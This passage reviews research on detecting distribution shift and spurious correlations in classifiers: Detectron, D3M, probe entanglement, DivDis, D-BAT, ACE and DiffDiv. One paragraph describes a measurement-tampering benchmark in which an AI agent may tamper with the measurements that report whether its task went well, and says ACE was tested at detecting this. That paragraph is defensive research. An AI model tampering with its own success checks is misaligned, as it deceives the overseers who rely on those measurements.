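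The comparison has limits. Nobody showed that the slides contained a complete spurious correlation, or that the disagreeing models had learned a rule a pathologist would recognise. The ensemble also did better when the researchers used the entropy of its averaged prediction as the score, detecting the new hospital 82% of the time from 50 slides, though only 14% from 10. For the heart patients, the Detectron used decision trees and the ensemble used neural networks, so the difference there is not due to the search alone.

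Flexible networks make the search harder to interpret. With enough training, the models learned to disagree on every input in the batch, whether the batch came from the old distribution or the new one. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend stopping training early, when the models disagree on about half of an ordinary batch. From that baseline, a mix rate of 1% could raise the disagreement rate to 50.5% at most. Chance typically moves the disagreement rate by about 3.5 percentage points in a batch of 200, so the test would almost certainly miss the conflict.

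The choice of model class also affects what the test can find. In a toy problem where the true boundary between two classes was quadratic, straight lines could not disagree on either of two shifted batches. Quadratic curves could disagree on the more distant batch, and more complex curves could disagree on both. Ginsberg and colleagues accept that a more complex class makes more shifts harmful by their definition, but they don't see this as a false alarm, because the training data do not show which curve is right. In another test, the Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a classifier trained on light-skinned celebrities received pictures of people with darker skin. The researchers warn that such alarms should not become a reason to deny these people a service.

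An alarm from this kind of test is also evidence of a shift. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that if a model disagrees with the classifier sufficiently more often on fresh samples of the new data than on fresh samples of the old data, the distribution must have changed. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly uses a learner that can refuse shifted data to build an algorithm that distinguishes training inputs from new ones slightly better than chance.

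### Newer tests and monitors

Training a model to disagree requires a smooth loss function, but the number of disagreements changes in jumps. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that the smooth losses in earlier work, including that of the Detectron, can be minimised without maximising the disagreement. Their own loss found more disagreement than earlier ones in almost 80% of the cases they tested and made the test for harmful shift more sensitive. A search may therefore find little disagreement because it used a poor loss.

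The Detectron's smooth loss can make the new model agree with the classifier on inputs where it should disagree. Suppose an input occurs in both datasets and the classifier labels it correctly. If the loss simply counted disagreements, the new model should disagree as soon as the input is more common in the weighted new data than in the training data. With ten classes, however, the smooth loss is lowest when the model agrees, until the input is nine times as common in the weighted new data as in the training data. This problem does not arise with two classes. It also does not arise for inputs that never occur in training, such as the desert cow, so it may be less serious for complete spurious correlations than for other shifts.

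The Detectron also needs the training data and new training runs to check each new batch, and hospitals may not be allowed to keep patient data that long. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both requirements with a monitor called D3M. They train one network with a probabilistic last layer, from which they can draw many slightly different sets of class scores. For each new batch, D3M finds the draw that disagrees most with the network's main prediction and compares that draw's rate of disagreement with the rates from ordinary batches.

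D3M detected the change of hospital in the tissue slides 89% of the time from 10 slides and 99% of the time from 50. For the heart patients, it detected the shift 69% of the time from 50 examples, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. These results are not directly comparable with the Detectron's, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a false alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures they give are the same as in the original paper, which allowed 5%.

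The researchers also tested whether D3M ignores harmless changes. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed over the following years, and D3M raised few false alarms. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, did much worse when the researchers mixed in other age groups, and D3M detected this about as well as the best other method.

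For the desert cow, D3M has a weakness that the Detectron lacks. All the variation between its draws comes from the last layer, so if the earlier layers have dropped the animal's shape, no draw can recover the animal rule. Nguyen and colleagues report that most draws agree with the main prediction, so to get more disagreement they also sample labels from each draw's softmax probabilities. But sampling from a network that is 99.97% confident will rarely produce a different label, so D3M may miss the same conflicts that softmax confidence misses. Nobody seems to have tested D3M on a complete spurious correlation.

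*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) instead trains a model to generate whole classifiers and tunes it to generate ones that disagree on the new batch. This could in principle vary every layer. Other monitors don't look for rival rules, but try to estimate whether performance has fallen. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) distinguishes a shift from a loss of performance, and uses uncertainty estimates to look for a loss of performance in regression models. For the swapped animals, a perfect performance monitor would raise an alarm if the classifier used the background but not if it used the animal, although the conflict between the two rules is the same in both cases.

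### Finding the rule in use

The most direct way to find out which rule a classifier applies is to show it cue-conflict inputs, on which the candidate rules disagree. Scimeca and colleagues used such inputs to show that their networks followed colour. The test can be small. If a classifier answers "camel" for all 20 of 20 randomly chosen pictures of cows in deserts, an engineer can be 95% confident that it does so for at least 86% of such pictures. But someone must first suspect that the classifier relies on the background, and then find or create the pictures.

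Removing a cue is not an adequate substitute for testing a network on conflicting cues. When Murali and colleagues blanked out the spurious half of their stacked pictures, they could tell whether a network had learned the intended half, but not which half it would follow if the two conflicted. In the linear example, one classifier misclassified the cow in the desert but correctly classified the cow against the blank wall.

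Attribution maps estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the classifier's score, and they work on ordinary inputs. In a linear classifier, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. Suppose the weights are 3 for background and 1 for shape, and an ordinary image of a camel on sand has values of 3 and 1 for those features. The background contributes 9 to the logit and the shape contributes 1, so an engineer could see that the classifier relies on the background without testing it on a cow in the desert. For deep networks, the contributions are only estimates.

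Murali and colleagues combine attribution maps with their layer-based measure of difficulty. If the classification of many training pictures settles in the first few layers, the network may be using a suspiciously easy feature. In their experiments, this pattern revealed the spurious feature within two passes through the training data. The pattern alone does not identify the feature, and the intended feature may also be easy. They suggest Grad-CAM, an attribution method that highlights influential regions of an image, to get an idea of what the network is using.

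A map of regions shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. It can separate a camel from the sand around it, or a chest drain from the lung. But in the pictures used by Scimeca and colleagues, the colour and the shape belonged to the same object, so a map that highlighted the object would fit a colour rule and a shape rule equally well.

### What a probe can show

If a linear probe can predict a property from a network's activations, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it. For example, a linear classifier with weights (1, 0) on background and shape relies only on the background. Its input still contains the animal's shape, so a probe could recover the shape perfectly, even though changing the shape would never change the classifier's prediction.

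Under a complete spurious correlation, an engineer can't train separate animal and background probes on the original data. Every picture labeled "camel" for the animal probe is labeled "sand" for the background probe, so both probes would learn from labels that split the pictures identically. To separate them, the engineer needs pictures of cows on sand or camels on grass, labeled with both animal and background. These pictures can also serve as cue-conflict inputs.

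Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tries to get more out of probes by comparing two of them. One predicts the intended label and the other predicts the shortcut, and each has a list of weights, w_c and w_s. The entanglement of the two is

| cos(w_c, w_s) | = | w_c · w_s | / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖).

It is 0 if the two directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie on the same line. Singh hypothesizes that a shortcut does most harm when its direction lines up with that of the intended label, and that a shortcut at right angles to the label may have little influence even when present.

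Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with three shortcuts. In one version of a sentiment task, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third shortcut was word overlap between two sentences, in a task of deciding whether one follows from the other. The table shows results when the shortcut held for 99% of the training examples. The gap is accuracy on test examples that follow the shortcut minus accuracy on examples without it (for word overlap, on a balanced set).

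| Shortcut | Model | Accuracy without the shortcut | Gap | Change in accuracy when training penalises entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 30.2 points | +10.0 points |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 37.4 points | +10.0 points |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 14.0 points | −0.2 points |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 11.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 15.0 points | +10.0 points |
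| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 13.0 points | +10.0 points |

Probes could read the speaker prefix from the activations almost perfectly, but the prefix's final entanglement with sentiment was below 0.01 in both models. For capitals, the entanglement was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. Singh concludes that a shortcut can be easy to decode without dominating the prediction. Capitals did more damage than the prefix, which supports this conclusion and the more general point that an accurate probe is poor evidence that a model uses the decoded feature.

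The results do not support the conclusion that a model makes little use of a feature when entanglement is low. Llama got every sentence right when the prefix was present and 86% right when it was missing, so it must have been using the prefix. This 14-point gap was almost as large as the one for word overlap, which Singh treats as a case of harmful entanglement. In a separate series of runs, the prefix produced a 30-point gap in Llama, twice the gap for word overlap.

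In the linear example, a feature at right angles to the intended one can still determine the label. The background probe has direction (1, 0) and the shape probe has direction (0, 1), so their entanglement is exactly zero. Yet the classifier with weights (3, 1) follows the background on every desert cow, because it adds the two features together and gives the background three times the weight. The cosine between the two probes does not measure those weights.

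The evidence is also thin. The work comes from a student workshop and covers two models with about a billion parameters each. All four improvements from the penalty are exactly 10.0 points, which is odd and makes independent replication more important. The entanglement measurements are not entirely consistent either. In an appendix chart, the values for the speaker prefix are roughly 0.1 in the deeper layers during training, about the same as for word overlap.

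Singh tested the models on sentences with the matching prefix and on sentences with no prefix. A negative sentence that begins with "Speaker 1:" would be a conflict input. Counting how often each model called such sentences positive would directly measure its use of the prefix.

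## Methods that search for conflicting hypotheses, and their limits

An ordinary ensemble depends on random seeds to produce different rules, while the Detectron trains models to disagree so that it can flag a whole batch. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE also search for rules that fit the training labels but disagree on unlabelled new pictures. These three methods are meant to separate the rival rules so that a designer can choose one.

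All three minimise a loss of the same general form:

loss = error of every rule on the training labels + α × penalty for too much agreement on the new inputs.

The number α sets the weight of the penalty. The methods define the penalty differently, and this affects which rules they find.

### DivDis: independent predictions

Lee and colleagues designed DivDis as one network with several final layers, or heads, each of which learns to predict the training labels. Rewarding the heads for every difference on the new pictures could fail to make them use different features. If the first head labels by background, the second could give the opposite label on every new picture while still relying on the background.

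DivDis instead makes the heads' labels statistically independent across the batch. Its penalty is the mutual information between the label ŷ₁ from one head and the label ŷ₂ from another:

I = Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) log₂ [ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / ( p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂) ) ].

The penalty compares two heads over a whole batch, whereas an ordinary ensemble's disagreement score compares the members on a single input. The penalty is zero if knowing one head's label doesn't help predict the other's. Suppose the batch contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand.

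| First head | Second head | New pictures on which they disagree | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | 0% | 1 bit |
| Background | Opposite of the background | 100% | 1 bit |
| Background | Animal | 50% | 0 bits |

Another term keeps each head's overall proportions of "cow" and "camel" predictions close to values the designer sets. Without it, a head could avoid the penalty by labeling every new picture "camel".

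To choose a head, DivDis sorts the new pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, and a person labels the top few. Lee and colleagues mostly used 16 labels, but one was enough in a test with handwritten digits stacked on photographs. Labelling random pictures is less efficient because labels for aligned pictures cannot separate the rules. If the mix rate is 0.1, there is a 19% chance that 16 random pictures include no conflict input.

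A designer may be able to choose the right head without any labels from the new data. Lee and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps of two heads for one training picture, which stacked a digit and a photograph. One head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, so anyone who knew that the photograph should determine the label could choose between them.

DivDis did well under complete spurious correlations. It beat ordinary ensembles on Waterbirds, and it did better with 4 labelled new pictures than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On the stacked pictures it was right more than 75% of the time, while standard training and two methods designed for incomplete correlations did no better than guessing. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital it reached 90.4% accuracy, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled slides.

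### D-BAT: disagreement on every new input

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train models one after another. The first model learns in the usual way and, because of simplicity bias, probably relies on the easiest feature. The second learns the same training labels, but each new input adds the penalty

A = −log [ p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the chance that labels drawn from the two models differ. If both models give the desert cow "camel" with 99% probability, the penalty is 3.9. If the second model gives "cow" with 99% instead, the penalty is 0.02.

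This penalty derives from a relative of the HΔH-divergence that allows only rules that fit the training data. The method provably works in a simple case where two yes-or-no features, such as colour and shape, each predict every training label, and the first model uses only colour. If the new inputs combine colours and shapes in ways missing from the training data, the second model learns to use only shape.

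Pagliardini and colleagues then tested D-BAT on three datasets with complete spurious correlations. In one version, the unlabelled inputs came from the same distribution as the test data. In the other, they showed different digits or objects. The table gives test accuracy. For D-BAT, this is the accuracy of the better of its two models.

| Training pictures | Standard training | D-BAT, new inputs like the test | D-BAT, other new inputs |
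|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit above clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit above photograph | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

For the coloured digits, the last column comes from an easier task with five classes instead of ten, on which standard training scored 27.1%. In the last row, the test pictures contained cars and trucks. When the unlabelled pictures showed other objects, such as frogs and cats, D-BAT lost about two thirds of its advantage over standard training.

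D-BAT can also make an ensemble less confident. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on pictures from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles were more than 90% confident on many of these pictures, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 70%. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% with D-BAT and 92% without it. D-BAT had used the other five CIFAR-10 classes as its new inputs, so the lower confidence carried over to a different dataset. But most of the CIFAR-100 pictures showed unfamiliar objects rather than conflicts between familiar features.

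### ACE: confident disagreement on a few inputs

A new batch may consist mostly of aligned inputs, so Daniels and colleagues designed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) to make the heads disagree on only part of the batch. The designer chooses the size of that part, called the mix rate lower bound, which should not exceed the true mix rate.

Take two heads and a batch of eight new pictures, two of which are conflict inputs, and set the lower bound to 0.25. One update has five steps:

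1. Each head gives every new picture a probability of "camel".
2. For each picture, ACE multiplies the heads' probabilities to get the chance that head 1 says "camel" and head 2 says "cow", and the chance of the reverse.
3. It divides the lower bound equally between these two kinds of disagreement, which gives 8 × 0.125 = 1 picture for each, and selects the picture with the highest chance.
4. It treats the selected disagreement as if it were a pair of correct labels, one for each head.
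5. It changes the weights slightly to lower the loss on these invented labels and on a batch of real training labels, and then starts again with new pictures.

| Picture | Head 1, "camel" | Head 2, "camel" | Chance of "camel" from head 1, "cow" from head 2 | Chance of the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three camels on sand | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Each of three cows on grass | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
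| Cow on sand | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Camel on grass | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Both heads start by labelling by background, but head 2 is less sure on the conflict inputs. ACE selects the cow on sand for one kind of disagreement and the camel on grass for the other. On the cow on sand, it trains head 1 towards "camel" and head 2 towards "cow". The penalty pushes each head in proportion to the probability that head still gives the other label, which is 0.1 for head 1 and 0.7 for head 2. The update therefore moves head 2 strongly towards the animal rule and makes head 1 slightly more certain of the background rule. The six aligned pictures add nothing to the penalty.

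ACE can select the right pictures even if both heads are almost certain of the same answer. In the linear example, the logit was 8 for the desert cow and 10 for a camel on sand. If both heads produce these logits, the chance of disagreement is about seven times higher for the desert cow, so ACE selects it first. Small differences between the heads then determine which one learns which rule. But as with a confidence threshold, an unusually faint camel on sand could rank just as high.

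### How the mix rate affects the three methods

A good penalty should be as low as possible for the correct pair of rules, a property that Daniels and colleagues call proper scoring. They prove that DivDis has this property only when the two rules' labels are independent on the new data, which means a mix rate of 0.5 if both labels are equally common. D-BAT has it only at a mix rate of 1. ACE has it whenever its lower bounds do not exceed the true rates.

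The table shows the penalty for a pair of heads, one following the animal rule and the other the background rule. The two labels are equally common, and each head is 99% confident. The DivDis figures are in bits and use the heads' final labels, so figures should be compared only within a column.

| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT, per new picture | ACE with a bound of 0.1, per selected picture | ACE with a bound of 0.5, per selected picture |
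|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 3.5 | 0.02 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At a mix rate of 0.1, ACE with a bound of 0.5 has to select four aligned pictures for every conflict picture and push one head towards a wrong label on each aligned picture. If the bound is too low, the correct pair of heads has a low penalty, but so do many other pairs, because the heads only have to disagree on a tenth of the pictures.

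Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlations, three artificial and three more realistic. They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 and measured how well the two heads together recovered both the intended and the spurious rule. The results largely followed the theory:

- ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose.
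- ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly below that.
- DivDis reached its own best result at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, although ACE with a bound of 0.5 was ahead of both there.

D-BAT's median result was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to datasets where neither rule is much simpler than the other, which leads D-BAT's first model to learn a mixture of the two.

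ACE's developers ran this comparison themselves. They have applied for a patent on the method, and two of the six, including Armstrong, work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the research. They also used test labels to match each head to a rule, so a user without such labels would still have to work out which rule each head follows.

The team also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds data, which contains some exceptions to the correlation. All heads learned only from the bird labels.

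| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Bird accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE with a bound of 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE with a bound of 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The clearest difference is in background accuracy. With the higher bound, one of ACE's heads learned to recognise the background, although the training labels were only for the bird. In the worst group, the gap between ACE and DivDis is small compared with the variation between runs.

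A user has to set the lower bound without knowing the mix rate. A bound above the true mix rate forces the heads to give wrong labels, so Daniels and colleagues propose trying a range of bounds and keeping the highest that does not clearly raise the loss on held-out data. This worked very well on artificial pictures and moderately well on real ones. But they chose the cut-off for a clear rise after seeing the true mix rates and test results, so the cut-off needs testing on other data.

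ACE was also applied to language models in a test for measurement tampering. An AI agent carries out a task, and several measurements indicate whether it went well. The measurements are always right on trusted examples, but the agent may have tampered with them on the others, so the rule "the measurements are positive" can conflict with the rule "the outcome is good".

ACE beat DivDis and two simple baselines on both datasets, and on one of them it came within a percentage point of the best method. The best method learns from cases where some measurements contradict others. ACE does not need such cases, so it would be better suited to an agent that never left these contradictions. The two language models had 350 million and one billion parameters, far fewer than leading models in 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how well a search would work on a leading model.

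### The objection that everything conflicts

A sufficiently flexible network can memorise any labels, so it can classify the training data correctly and still give any combination of labels to a batch of new pictures. There are over a million ways to label 20 new pictures as cows or camels (2²⁰), and half of them label any given picture "cow". A method that looked only for disagreement between functions that fit the training data would therefore flag an ordinary new picture of a cow on grass as readily as one of a cow in the desert.

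Requiring many diverse rules does not solve this. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that for n new inputs with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 fitting rules that are diverse, in that any two agree on at most half of the inputs, but none is right on more than half.

The smallest interesting case has two new pictures, both of cows. Three rules could label them "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel". Any two rules agree on at most one of the two pictures, and none labels more than one correctly. With 1,000 new pictures, a search could return 1,999 diverse rules, none of which labels more than half the pictures correctly.

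Excluding rules that memorise labels would not remove the problem entirely. In Armstrong's example of stacked zeros and ones, hundreds of fragments of the digits each predict the label, and none of the rules based on them is especially contrived. A zero with a gap in its upper left curve could make one of these rules disagree with all the others. Almost any unusual pen stroke would then count as a conflict.

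Yet DivDis and D-BAT have found useful rules with only two heads or models, even with large unlabelled datasets. Disagreement alone cannot explain this, so something else must steer the search towards meaningful rules. The main candidates are the new data, the network's bias towards simple rules, and a person who chooses among the results.

### Letting the new data select the features

Armstrong replies in the AXRP interview that unlabelled data show which features don't always occur together. If a batch contains zeros above ones and ones above zeros, the hundreds of rules reduce to two groups, those that use the top digit and those that use the bottom digit.

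This helps with rules that rely on recognisable fragments, but a function that memorises arbitrary labels can still disagree with both groups. The reply also depends on the batch containing the right combinations in suitable proportions.

Benoit and colleagues measured how much the proportions matter, using the spurious ratio, which is 1 minus the mix rate when there are two rules. In a version of the problem with points in four quadrants, the first model split the plane horizontally and the correct rule split it vertically. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT's second model found the vertical split. A version of DivDis that trains its models one after another found a diagonal, because the diagonal disagrees with the first model on half of the new points. At a mix rate of 0.5, this version of DivDis found the vertical split and D-BAT did not.

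The same pattern appeared with digits stacked on photographs. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at mix rates other than its best, and changing the penalty's weight or adding more rules did not make up for the loss. Both methods fell to chance as the mix rate approached zero, as any method must if the rival rules give the same labels on all the new data.

ACE adapts better to different mix rates, but rare conflicts remain difficult. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 new pictures, and at a mix rate of 1%, about 53% of such batches contain no conflict input. If the lower bound is also 1%, the version of ACE described above rounds 0.32 pictures for each kind of disagreement down to zero, so it never selects any. Another version pools the two kinds and rounds up to one picture, so in more than half of its updates it would train the heads to disagree about an aligned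 picture. Larger batches would reduce this problem.

### Preferring simple rules

Simplicity bias makes ordinary ensembles miss conflicts, but it can help a search avoid contrived rules. Pagliardini and colleagues say that D-BAT looks for the best of the few simplest rules, which may not be the simplest one. Daniels and colleagues argue that ACE favours well-separated rules because training on definite labels pushes the boundary between classes away from the selected pictures and into regions with few pictures. They assume that such gaps separate the concepts people use.

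Benoit and colleagues found evidence that simplicity still guides the search. The rules that DivDis and D-BAT found were diverse, but they were also easy for the network to learn. The result therefore depends on the network. On two image datasets, changing from the best to the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. No combination was best on both datasets, and the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy did badly on both.

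Adding more rules did not make up for a worse network. On Waterbirds with a complete correlation, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy with the second-best network stayed at 57.1% as the number of models rose from two to five. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%, and its accuracy dropped with many more heads, up to 64.

The best network also depends on the new unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, then found two other labellings, one that a simple fully connected network learned most readily and one that a ResNet18 learned most readily. The training set contained only pictures on which both labellings agreed with the correct one. They then ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled pictures.

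| Unlabelled pictures | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's preferred labels are always wrong, the ResNet18's are wrong half of the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet18's preferred labels are always wrong, the fully connected network's are wrong half of the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT worked when its first model's rule was wrong on every new picture, but did little better than guessing when that rule was wrong on half of them. The labelled training data were the same in all four cases, so a designer can't tell from those data alone which network is best for the search.

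A preference for simple rules can also make the search fail. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails if distinguishing the new data from the training data is easier than learning another useful feature. For example, if the new data were pictures taken at dusk, the second model could reverse the first model's answers on dark pictures without learning anything about animals. Daniels and colleagues describe a similar risk for ACE. They suggest penalising differences between the network's representations of old and new data, but leave this to future work.

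### Asking a person

A person can settle a conflict between two good candidates with one label, but needs many more if nothing limits the candidates. For example, if every labelling of 1,000 pictures is possible, labelling one picture provides no information about the other 999, so the person has to label them all.

The person also can't choose a rule that the search didn't find, which is why Benoit and colleagues consider finding the rules the more critical stage. Their experiments assume that someone always picks the best available candidate, so the drops of up to 30 percentage points occurred even with a perfect choice.

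In the AXRP interview, Armstrong lists several other ways to choose between extensions of a concept, including relying on human feedback, idealising that feedback, and taking the simplest option at each point. He says nobody yet knows which will work better and that some may fail immediately.

### When no conflict inputs are available

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE need unlabelled examples of the conflict, or at least similar pictures, during training. But the first picture of a cow in the desert may appear only after the classifier is in use. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) try to create the missing pictures with DiffDiv, described in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*.

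DiffDiv uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures like those in its training set. In the training data, the features always occurred together. Early in training, the model produced many new combinations of features, but the pictures did not yet resemble the data. Later, it produced more realistic pictures and still created some new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that hearts never had in training. With even more training, it reproduced the original combinations almost exactly, so DiffDiv has to stop training before then.

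The researchers generated 3,000 pictures with such a model and trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks to disagree on them. They repeated this with five penalties and compared the results with those from real pictures of new combinations. The table shows the share of networks that still relied mainly on the easiest feature.

| Dataset | Easiest feature | No search for diversity | Real new combinations | Generated pictures |
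|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Colour | 100% | 84–99% | 89–96% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Ethnicity | 100% | 62–94% | 77–98% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Pale skin | 100% | 86–100% | 91–100% |

The third column is further evidence that networks trained from different seeds learn the same rule. In an ordinary ensemble of 100 networks, none relied mainly on another feature. If even 3% of training runs led to another feature, an ensemble of this size would include at least one such network about 95% of the time.

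The paper's abstract claims that DiffDiv is enough to remove dependence on the easiest feature, but in every case at least 77% of the networks still relied mainly on it. A minority of networks relying on other features might still be enough for a warning signal. If 11% of the networks confidently chose one of two possible labels on a conflict input and the rest confidently chose the other, the ensemble's disagreement would be about 0.5 bits.

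Making the networks disagree considerably reduced their accuracy on held-out data like the training set. With generated pictures, average accuracy fell from 100% to between 76% and 92% for the simple shapes, and from 92% to between 76% and 84% for UTKFace. On CelebA, the penalty adapted from DivDis kept accuracy at 86%, but every network still relied on pale skin.

Networks with such error rates are no longer among the hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Two networks that are each right on 78% of ordinary pictures can disagree on up to 44% of them, so disagreement in such an ensemble is weak evidence of a conflict between equally good rules. Scimeca and colleagues suggest excluding the inaccurate networks, but the published averages do not show how many of the networks that stopped relying on the easiest feature would remain.
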